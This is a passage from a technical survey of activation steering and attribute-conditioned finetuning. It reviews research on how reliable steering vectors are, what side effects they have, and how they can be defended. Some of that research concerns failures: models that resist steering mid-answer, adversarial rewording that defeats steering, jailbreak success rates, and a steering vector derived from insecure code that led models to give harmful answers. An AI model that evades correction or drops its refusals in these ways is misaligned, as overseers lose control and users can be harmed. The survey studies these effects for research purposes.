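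This experiment also shows that closer agreement does not always predict more reliable steering. In the thesis, prompts with an instruction and no answer letter produced differences that agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, but these vectors steered no more reliably. A likely reason is that the differences agree partly because all the positive prompts for a behaviour start with the same instruction. Braun acknowledges that the link between geometry and steerability is a correlation, and measured it in only one model.

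### Other models and other steering methods

Most papers on steering test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36, from 14 families and with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It covered three methods, none of them CAA: DoLa, which aims to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one, and two kinds of vector that stand in for worked examples in a prompt.

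DoLa did well in its original tests on the first LLaMA models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that it helped LLaMA 7B, raising its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models they tried, only Pythia 6.9B improved on this measure. Llama 3 8B stayed at 32%, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

The other two methods are closer to CAA. A model given several pairs such as "hot, cold" will usually supply the opposite of the next word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the residual stream when the model receives a word without examples. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, recorded after the examples, and it replaces the activations at that layer. Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation,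 and compared the results with the model's accuracy when given five examples.

Function vectors with their default settings reached at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the number of heads and the steering strength raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35%. These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture but found no clear pattern. Post-training had no consistent effect either, since function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models and task vectors worked worse.

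These results qualify the conclusion that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The same behaviours may have been easy to steer in both Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, but across a wider range of models the choice of model matters a great deal, at least for these methods. A developer who moves to a new model can't assume that a published steering method will work on it.

### Rewording and typos

Users make spelling mistakes and phrase the same question in different ways. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested whether such changes can stop steering from working. They used five models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, six sets of yes-or-no questions about a model's character, and four ways of finding the steering direction, including the average difference used in CAA and the probes from inference-time intervention.

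Three search programs looked for synonyms or small spelling changes that would make steering fail while keeping the meaning of the question similar. A search stopped once the steered model gave the desired answer a probability below 30%. The results therefore describe a worst case, closer to a deliberate attempt to defeat the steering than to careless typing.

The searches succeeded on 45% to 95% of the questions in the main results. These rates overstate the weakness of steering, because the programs were designed to lower the probability of the desired answer whether or not the vector had produced it. On questions about conscientiousness, for example, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 gave the desired answer an average probability of 0.94 without steering and 0.93 with the CAA-style vector. Steering had almost no effect on these questions, so the search's 90% success rate came from overturning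 the model's ordinary answer.

A better measure is the share of questions on which steering still pushes in the right direction. On the conscientiousness questions, that share fell from 97% to 52% for the CAA-style vector in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 90% to 41% in Qwen 3 14B. The largest drop for any method was 64 points. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the share was often close to 50% even before the changes, so it had little room to fall.

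Le and Le then computed new vectors from reworded examples. In the medium-sized and large models, this restored part of the effect for CAA-style vectors and one other method, mostly without making them worse on clean questions. But rewording also changed which layer worked best for steering, and an automatic method for choosing the layer often failed to find the new one.

### Writing styles, new tasks and several vectors at once

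Questions with one-letter answers are far from what most users want to control. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied writing style, which is closer to the preferences that RLHF fixes for everyone. They made vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 36 traits, such as a formal tone, bullet points, rhyme and the style of a children's book.

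They followed the persona vector method, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the instructions and questions. For each trait, they tried two layers and a range of strengths, and kept the combination that expressed the trait most strongly while scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. GPT-4.1-mini did the scoring. The first tests show steering under favourable conditions, because they used the same kind of short question as the extraction, such as how to improve at public speaking.

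Even so, some traits barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, the third person, question-and-answer structure and conditional sentences. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and words that imitate sounds worked only in Llama.

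Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering suits traits that affect the whole text and resemble what models normally write better than it suits unusual or local devices. The results fit the part about resemblance better than the part about scope. Steering worked well for rhetorical questions and capitals, which appear only here and there in a text, but badly for a screenplay format, which shapes every line.

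The next test of the vectors used emails and summaries from PLUME, a writing benchmark that supplies a source document and a set of style preferences. There were 25 documents from each of nine sources, which gave 125 summaries and 100 emails to write. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, which are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models. But the tweet style became much stronger in both, even though it had been one of the worst traits on short questions.

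Some of this drop probably has other causes. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best on short questions, and settings chosen this way usually do worse on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues also note that the results depend on the judge that scores the text. In practice, it is better to tune a vector on the task it is meant for.

The same weakness can appear in a vector found by gradient descent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes vectors trained directly on labelled examples of a numerical task. The steered model did about as well as a finetuned one on whole-number inputs, like those in the training data, but much worse on inputs between the whole numbers. There, its $R^2$ (the share of variation in the correct answers that its predictions explain) fell from 0.39 to 0.11.

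A user may also want several traits at once, such as short, informal answers without emojis. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to combine vectors:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from one vector the part that points along the other, then add both at the same layer.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at a separate layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own best strength and average the results.
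- **Unit norm:** rescale all the vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

The table shows the results for pairs of traits on the short questions. The change is the average difference, in points out of 100, from each trait's score when steered alone.

| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
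| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Adding one more trait lowered scores by at least 15 points with every method. Only the unit-norm method kept average coherence above the threshold of 75, but one trait often dominated the other.

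Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors on the emails and summaries. GPT-4o rated each preference from −2 to 2, and most methods averaged zero or less with four traits. Most methods also made the text incoherent, but with unit norm it became more coherent as the number of traits grew.

A short calculation explains this. Suppose the $n$ vectors are perpendicular, with directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of length 1. The unit-norm method adds

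$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\,(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$$

which moves the activation by $\alpha/n$ along each trait and by $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ in total. At a fixed strength, each of four traits gets a quarter of the push that a single trait would get, while the total change to the activation is half as large. The text stays readable because the steering has become weaker. To give all four traits their full push, developers would have to raise the strength until the total change was twice as large as for one trait, and large changes are what make text incoherent. Real trait vectors overlap, so these numbers are only approximate, but Subbiah and colleagues also expect the strength to need retuning whenever the number of traits changes.

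They tested two small models, used only language models as judges, and did not fully tune every combination. Better settings might recover some of the losses. But a user who could switch traits on and off freely would create thousands of combinations, too many to tune in advance.

### Models that resist steering

A steered model can also start to show the behaviour and then stop. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday or technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability,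 with a stray reference to a law of optics.

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers set each one's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku split the responses into attempts and scored them. Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved it in 3.8%. The smaller models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

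McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features in Llama 3.3 70B that respond differently when an answer doesn't match its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not reduce it. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

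A model can detect a mistake by reading its own text, without access to its activations. The ICML 2026 version of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that the off-topic text itself often triggers the restart, but that this doesn't fully explain how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues.

Resistance to steering is so far a minor problem for controlling style. McKenzie and colleagues found it in fewer than one response in 25, and only at moderate strengths, because stronger steering left the model unable to recover. Their vectors also worked against the user's question, which a vector for humour or brevity usually doesn't do. The true rate may be higher, though, because they counted only corrections that the model announced.

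The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* uses this result in a more general argument. If steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. The post argues that the useful range in between may shrink to nothing as models improve. Its author is most concerned about safety tests in which researchers steer a model to make it less aware that it is being tested.

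The author had Claude run a small test on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. Each model was asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and the steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". Steering could make smaller models answer "owl" while they still solved simple coding problems, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

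In the comments, one reader objected that this was the simplest form of steering, and that better vectors may be enough for larger models. Another recommended steering at more layers. The author agreed that better methods might work, but replied that safety would then depend on researchers finding a new method each time the old one failed. The author also suspects that false facts are unusually hard to induce because larger models store facts more redundantly, but still worries that the difficulty grew with model size.

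The test is too narrow to support a forecast. Each vector came from a single pair of words, a method that was already unreliable in 2023, and changing a model's tone doesn't require it to contradict something it knows. Other evidence on size is mixed. Da Silva and colleagues tried task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven responded reasonably well. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether size, architecture or training made Llama 3.3 70B more resistant. Models can already detect steering to a small extent, and according to the post, developers can fairly easily finetune them to detect it better.

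## What stronger steering damages

In every steering method described so far, the developer must choose the steering strength $\alpha$. If it is too low, the answers don't change. If it is too high, the sum $h + \alpha v$ falls outside the range of activations that the later layers handled in training, and the text becomes incoherent. Even when the text still reads well, steering can lower the quality of answers, reduce accuracy on knowledge tests or change behaviour unrelated to the vector's purpose.

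### What happens as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of $\alpha$ in a simplified model that turns each context directly into a vector, with no layers in between. They used a vector built as a difference of averages, as in CAA. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ in the examples with the behaviour, minus its average in the examples without it. Steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the token's score, up to a constant, so in context $c$ its probability becomes

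$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\; e^{\,\alpha M(z)}}{Z_\alpha(c)}$$

where $Z_\alpha(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $M(z)$ in place of the reward and $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$, although here it applies to single tokens instead of whole responses.

Suppose a model is about to describe someone's mood, has three words to choose from, and receives a vector for joy:

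| Word | $M(z)$ | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0 | 60% | 28% | 1% |
| happy | 1 | 30% | 38% | 13% |
| ecstatic | 2 | 10% | 34% | 86% |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "ecstatic" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, while those of the tokens with the highest $M(z)$ keep rising. Steering is useful at strengths where words that fit the behaviour have become likely but one or two of them have not yet displaced the rest.

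They also calculated the cost in cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises. For small strengths, it rises by approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \overline{\operatorname{Var}(M)}$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage, while the probability of the behaviour at first rises only in proportion to the strength. Weak steering is cheap, but each further increase costs more than the last.

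In a real transformer, the damage eventually levels off. The model rescales the activations before each attention and feed-forward layer, so once $\alpha v$ is much longer than $h$, the rescaled sum is practically $v$ alone and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models. Cross-entropy on web text rose and then levelled off, whether they steered towards a behaviour or away from it. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

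Finding the useful range of steering strengths takes work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 behaviours on three small models, using 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths to generate 1.4 million steered answers. GPT-5-nano labelled an answer as under-steered if the behaviour was missing and over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

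A developer who tunes the strength should do better, since these averages include many settings that are obviously too weak or too strong. But the best range varied widely between behaviours and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. Some behaviours went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations during the first six tokens of an answer, so a developer can search for a good strength without generating every answer in full. Its macro-F1 score was about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on behaviours absent from its training data.

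Developers can't assume that a steering strength from another paper will work for them, because its effect also depends on the vector's length and on which layers and tokens receive the vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), text turned into gibberish above a strength of 0.4, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 for inference-time intervention.

### Lower-quality answers

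In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured the damage stronger steering does to a chatbot, Llama 2 7B Chat. To make it resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, they built a vector from good and bad answers to dangerous requests. The table shows how often two sets of attacks succeeded and the model's score on MT-Bench, the chat test mentioned earlier.

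| Strength (sign omitted) | Ordinary jailbreaks: success | Stronger attack: success | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |

The last increase in steering strength brought most of the benefit against the stronger attack and most of the damage. Stickland and colleagues compare a loss of one MT-Bench point to halving pretraining compute. The model lost almost two points, and the stronger attack still worked about three times out of four.

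### Knowledge, reasoning and unrelated behaviour

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) steered four small models to refuse harmful requests the models had previously answered. Adding the vector on every prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, by 6 to 22 percentage points. Mistral 7B dropped from 62% to 40%, where guessing gives 25%.

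Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found much less damage to reasoning. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly to reduce hallucination and bias. (The same technique can also weaken a model's refusals.) They then measured how far the models' scores moved on tests of everything else:

$$\text{side effects} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

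Here $y_d$ is the score on test $d$ without steering. The measure counts improvements as well as losses. For reasoning, it stayed below 2 percentage points in every case. One likely reason for the difference from *PatchBench* is that Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, the side effects often more than doubled.

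Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed more, by over 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. The social tests covered sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Some changes had no obvious connection to the vector's purpose. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. Reducing one kind of bias in Qwen could make another worse.

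The side effects of steering depended on the combination of model, method and target. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition, the overlap between feature directions, causes them, but they did not test this.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more serious side effect. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that finetuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in areas unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can do the same.

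They first finetuned a copy of each model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the requests, without the answers, through both models. At each chosen layer, they subtracted the original's activations from the copy's and averaged the differences over the tokens of each request, then over all requests. The resulting vector is the average change that finetuning made to the activations. They added it to the original model at a strength of 3 while the model processed a prompt and began its answer.

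The tests were StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which contain 313 and 300 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated both harmful and coherent. The original models had already undergone ordinary post-training.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original / finetuned / steered | HEx-PHI: original / finetuned / steered |
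|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0 / 12 / 18 | 0 / 22 / 27 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 / 13 / 20 | 0 / 26 / 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0 / 20 / 23 | 0 / 29 / 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 2 / 22 / 58 | 4 / 33 / 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 / 2 / 11 | 3 / 7 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 1 / 20 | 4 / 8 / 34 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than finetuning in every model. The harmful answers contained less irrelevant code, which made them more usable. In Qwen 3.5 27B, vectors built from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect. A vector built the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers, so the effect depends on what the vector represents.

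Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than finetuning on the same data, but the comparison is uneven because a steering strength of 3 adds three times the average change that finetuning made. In a separate test on Qwen 3.5 27B, which steered more layers, a strength of 1 led to only one harmful answer in 313. Whether steering is more dangerous than finetuning in this model is also uncertain. The steered model's StrongREJECT rate was 23% in the main results but 34% in a comparison of layers that seems to have used the same settings. That 11-point difference is larger than the gap between steering and finetuning.

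The tests also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment, which includes bad answers to harmless, open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues note that a model can be misaligned in this sense and still refuse direct requests for harm. Their results are good evidence that a vector derived from insecure code can undermine refusals on unrelated subjects, but they don't show how the steered models would answer an ordinary user.

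The separate test on Qwen 3.5 27B also shows that incoherence can hide harm. The rate of coherent harmful answers peaked at 37% with a steering strength of 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent, so the drop reflected incoherence rather than greater safety.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

One remedy is to let the strength vary with the input. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, first collect prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour without steering, and record its activations at the last token. They simplify these activations to a few main dimensions and measure how far a new activation lies from their average, relative to their spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance $d$. At each token and layer, the method uses the largest strength that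 keeps the steered activation within a limit:

$$\alpha = \max\,\{\,a : d(h + a v) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the recorded activations fall. The method skips layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples poorly.

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, which average $(4, 0)$ with standard deviations of 1 and 2 when the behaviour is present. Let $\varepsilon = 2$ and $v = (2, 0)$. An activation at $(0, 0)$ gets a strength of 3, which moves it to $(6, 0)$, the far edge of the normal range. An activation at $(3, 0)$ is already inside the range and gets a strength of 1.5. No strength can bring an activation at $(0, 5)$ into the range, because its second number alone is 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so the method uses 2, the strength that brings it closest.

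Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three open-ended tasks. Depending on the model, in-distribution steering produced the behaviour in an average of 43% to 64% of the answers that had lacked it, compared with a net 26% to 41% for CAA at a fixed strength of 1. Its text was slightly less natural than CAA's. In Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, was 4.6 for in-distribution steering and 4.1 for CAA. Another adaptive method, which has no in-distribution limit, reached 11.9 in the same model.

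The limit therefore allowed stronger steering without a collapse, but it did not make the text more fluent than CAA's. Vogels and colleagues tried CAA only at strengths of 1 and 1.5, and in Gemma 2 2B their own method steered more strongly on average than CAA at strength 1 on all three tasks. A better fixed strength for CAA might have closed part of the gap.

### Steering only when a condition is met

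In-distribution steering still changes harmless prompts that need no steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which represents a type of prompt. They find it from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } |\cos(h, c)| > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

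where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. A search over examples sets the threshold $\theta$ and the layer at which to check it. Once a prompt meets the condition, steering stays on for the rest of the answer. Developers can combine conditions, or reverse one so that a model refuses everything except legal questions.

Lee and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to name two countries that use the euro. When a refusal vector was always on, the model declined to answer. When the vector was applied only if a condition was met, the model answered, but it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

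Canesse and colleagues compared constant and conditional steering on harmful prompts, including reworded versions, and on harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused: unsteered / constant / conditional | Harmless prompts not refused: unsteered / constant / conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 98.6 / 66.8 / 82.4 |
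| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 99.2 / 63.2 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 97.1 / 47.8 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 98.8 / 28.4 / 76.8 |

The condition prevented many needless refusals but let more harmful prompts through. It also reduced the drop in MMLU scores to between 0.1 and 3.4 points. Llama lost only 0.1 points yet refused over a quarter of the harmless prompts, so a knowledge test alone would not have shown the damage.

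Conditional steering depends on recognising the right inputs. Siu and colleagues found that it reduced side effects for most targets but worked poorly for bias, because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration and the steering switched on too often. Conditional steering against hallucination still made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

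A separate classifier can also decide whether to steer. Stickland and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety model, for this. It correctly judged every MT-Bench question safe, so the chatbot answered them all without steering. The classifier flagged only 70% of the prompts in their jailbreak test, though some of the others were not clearly harmful.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

Classifiers make mistakes, so Stickland and colleagues also tried to make steering less harmful when it is applied to the wrong prompt. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model before anyone steers it. During training, the software adds randomly chosen vectors at random strengths while the model processes ordinary questions. A LoRA then learns to bring the steered model's predictions back to those of the original, unsteered model $\pi_0$:

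$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta^{\,v}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta^{\,v}$ is the model in training with vector $v$ added. This training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether, but the vector still worked on jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to how much jailbreaks differ from the training questions.

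At a steering strength of 0.5, the trained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. The original model scored 6.05 under the same steering and 6.53 without steering, so the training recovered about four-fifths of the loss. At 0.75, the training raised the score from 4.67 to 5.17, recovering only about a quarter of the loss, while the stronger attack succeeded 74% of the time in both models. The same trained model also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers steered it against sycophancy, so developers may not need to repeat the training for every new vector.

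Finetuning was still the stronger defence against ordinary jailbreaks. Without steering, a LoRA trained with DPO, partly on the data used for the steering vector, cut their success rate from 20.3% to 14.3% and scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. Adding KL-then-steer and a weak steering vector lowered the rate only slightly further, to 13.5%, and the score to 6.30. The paper reports a 44% reduction in jailbreaks for this combination, but the rates in its main results amount to a reduction of about a third. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of finetuning but does not replace it.

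## Finetuning on responses labelled with attribute scores

Attribute-conditioned SFT avoids the abnormal activations that strong steering causes, because the user's settings are ordinary text and the model was trained on many thousands of responses preceded by similar text. However, developers have to finetune the model and find or create scores for every response in the data.

### Control codes, returns and "good" tokens

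The idea is older than ChatGPT. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a control code, usually the name of its source. The loss is the usual one for language models, except that each prediction also depends on the code $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

When the prompt was "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the code for reviews produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." Users could also add a star rating to the reviews code, an early example of requesting text by its score.

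Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same approach to reinforcement learning. They trained a transformer on recordings of an agent's actions and put a number before each action, the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the recording:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The model only learns to predict the next action. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high return, and the model predicts actions that led to high returns in the data.

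In one task, an agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 labelled recordings of random actions, and it succeeded 94.6% of the time. A model that imitated all the recordings without using labels succeeded 1.6% of the time. But a model that imitated only the successful recordings reached 95.1%, so using labels was no better than discarding the failures. Labels helped more when data was scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, the model trained with labels scored 267.5. Imitation scored 138.9 with all the data and less with only the best parts of it.

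Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, illustrate a limit of this method with three recordings that earn 80, 81 and 75 points. Under the usual conditions, a model trained on them can reproduce the 81-point recording but can't combine the best steps from different recordings into a better one.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) used scores during pretraining. Each sentence or line of code in the training data got a "good" token in front of it if an automatic scorer rated it above a threshold, and a "bad" token otherwise. The trained model then generated text from a prompt that began with the "good" token. In models with 124 million parameters, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Removing low-scoring documents from the data also worked well, but it damaged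 the model's general abilities more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the aim was to avoid leaking personal information, using the tokens throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), while the best method that used feedback only in the second half of training gave 0.0018. This is a reason to expect less from labels added only in finetuning, as in SteerLM.

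Researchers are still developing the pretraining version. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two tokens with 844 features and gave them to the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model was about as steerable as a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size and resisted adversarial prompts much better. The method requires pretraining a new model, so developers can't use it to adapt an existing one.

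### SteerLM's four steps

SteerLM applies labels to the finetuning of chatbots and uses several scores at once. Dong and colleagues started with Open Assistant, a public dataset in which volunteers had written conversations and rated each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven of these, converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and wrote them as a line of text like this one:

`quality:7,toxicity:1,humor:8,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:6,not_appropriate:1`

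The first step is to train an attribute prediction model, which has a similar role to the reward model in RLHF. It is a language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and writes the line of scores $v$, one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APM}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})$$

In the second step, this model labels the training data by choosing the most probable token at each position. It can label datasets that have no ratings, such as the 348,600 conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It also rescores the Open Assistant responses by a single standard, because the volunteers made mistakes and some were stricter than others.

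The third step is attribute-conditioned SFT. Developers take a fresh copy of the base model and train it to produce each response from the prompt and the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACSFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss with $v$ added to the input. The table shows an invented training example in SteerLM's format.

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
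|---|---|---|
| Question | How do I keep my desk tidy? | No |
| Scores | quality:7,toxicity:1,humor:8,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:6,not_appropriate:1 | No |
| Response | Own one pencil and no paper. | Yes |

Special markers separate the parts. In a longer conversation, each response has its own line of scores. The attribute prediction model uses the same format with the last two parts swapped, so the scores come last, and only they count towards the loss.

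In the fourth step, the finetuned model generates new training data. Dong and colleagues collected every combination of scores in the data with a quality of 9, picked from these at random, and had the model answer the training prompts with them. The attribute prediction model then scored the new responses $y'$, and they finetuned the model again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACSFT 2}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y'_t \mid v'', x, y'_{<t})$$

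Here $v''$ contains the scores the response received, which may differ from the ones requested. If the model was asked for a quality of 9 and wrote a response that scored 6, the response goes into the data with a 6. As in PPO, the model learns from its own text. In principle, this step can also overcome the limit that Liu and colleagues describe, since a new response can be better than any in the original data.

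To use the finished model, someone has to supply a line of scores. For their main tests, Dong and colleagues requested the highest quality and helpfulness and set everything else to zero:

`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

A user who wants a funnier answer changes `humor:0` to `humor:9`. An application could offer this as a slider and write the line itself.

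### Why a bad response can be useful data

Without labels, ordinary SFT teaches the model a mixture of the good and bad responses in the data:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, v)$$

Suppose a quarter of the responses to a type of question have a quality of 9 and the rest have a quality of 3. A model that is finetuned without the scores and fits this data perfectly will give a response of quality 9 a quarter of the time. If the scores $v$ are in the input, the model learns the distribution $p(y \mid x, v)$ of responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ for each value of $v$, and a user who requests a 9 gets a response of that quality every time. The worse responses can still teach the model about the subject, the language and the format of a conversation.

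Real models fit their data less neatly, but experiments support the idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The finetuned model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. In a second run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish answers only. When tested without the instruction, this model reliably answered in French.

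A label doesn't remove the behaviour, however. The paper also finetuned models on insecure code with a label that kept the harmful effects out of their normal answers. Telling these models "You write insecure code", a sentence not used as the label in training, could still bring those effects back. A model trained on toxic responses labelled as toxic may likewise produce them for users who never change the toxicity setting.

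The labels also have to be accurate. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on political writing that always favoured one side, with each piece labelled by which side it favoured and how strongly. They then prompted the model with a label for unbiased writing, which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model reached 82.0% before finetuning, so training on the biased data made the writing less even-handed even when the labels were accurate.

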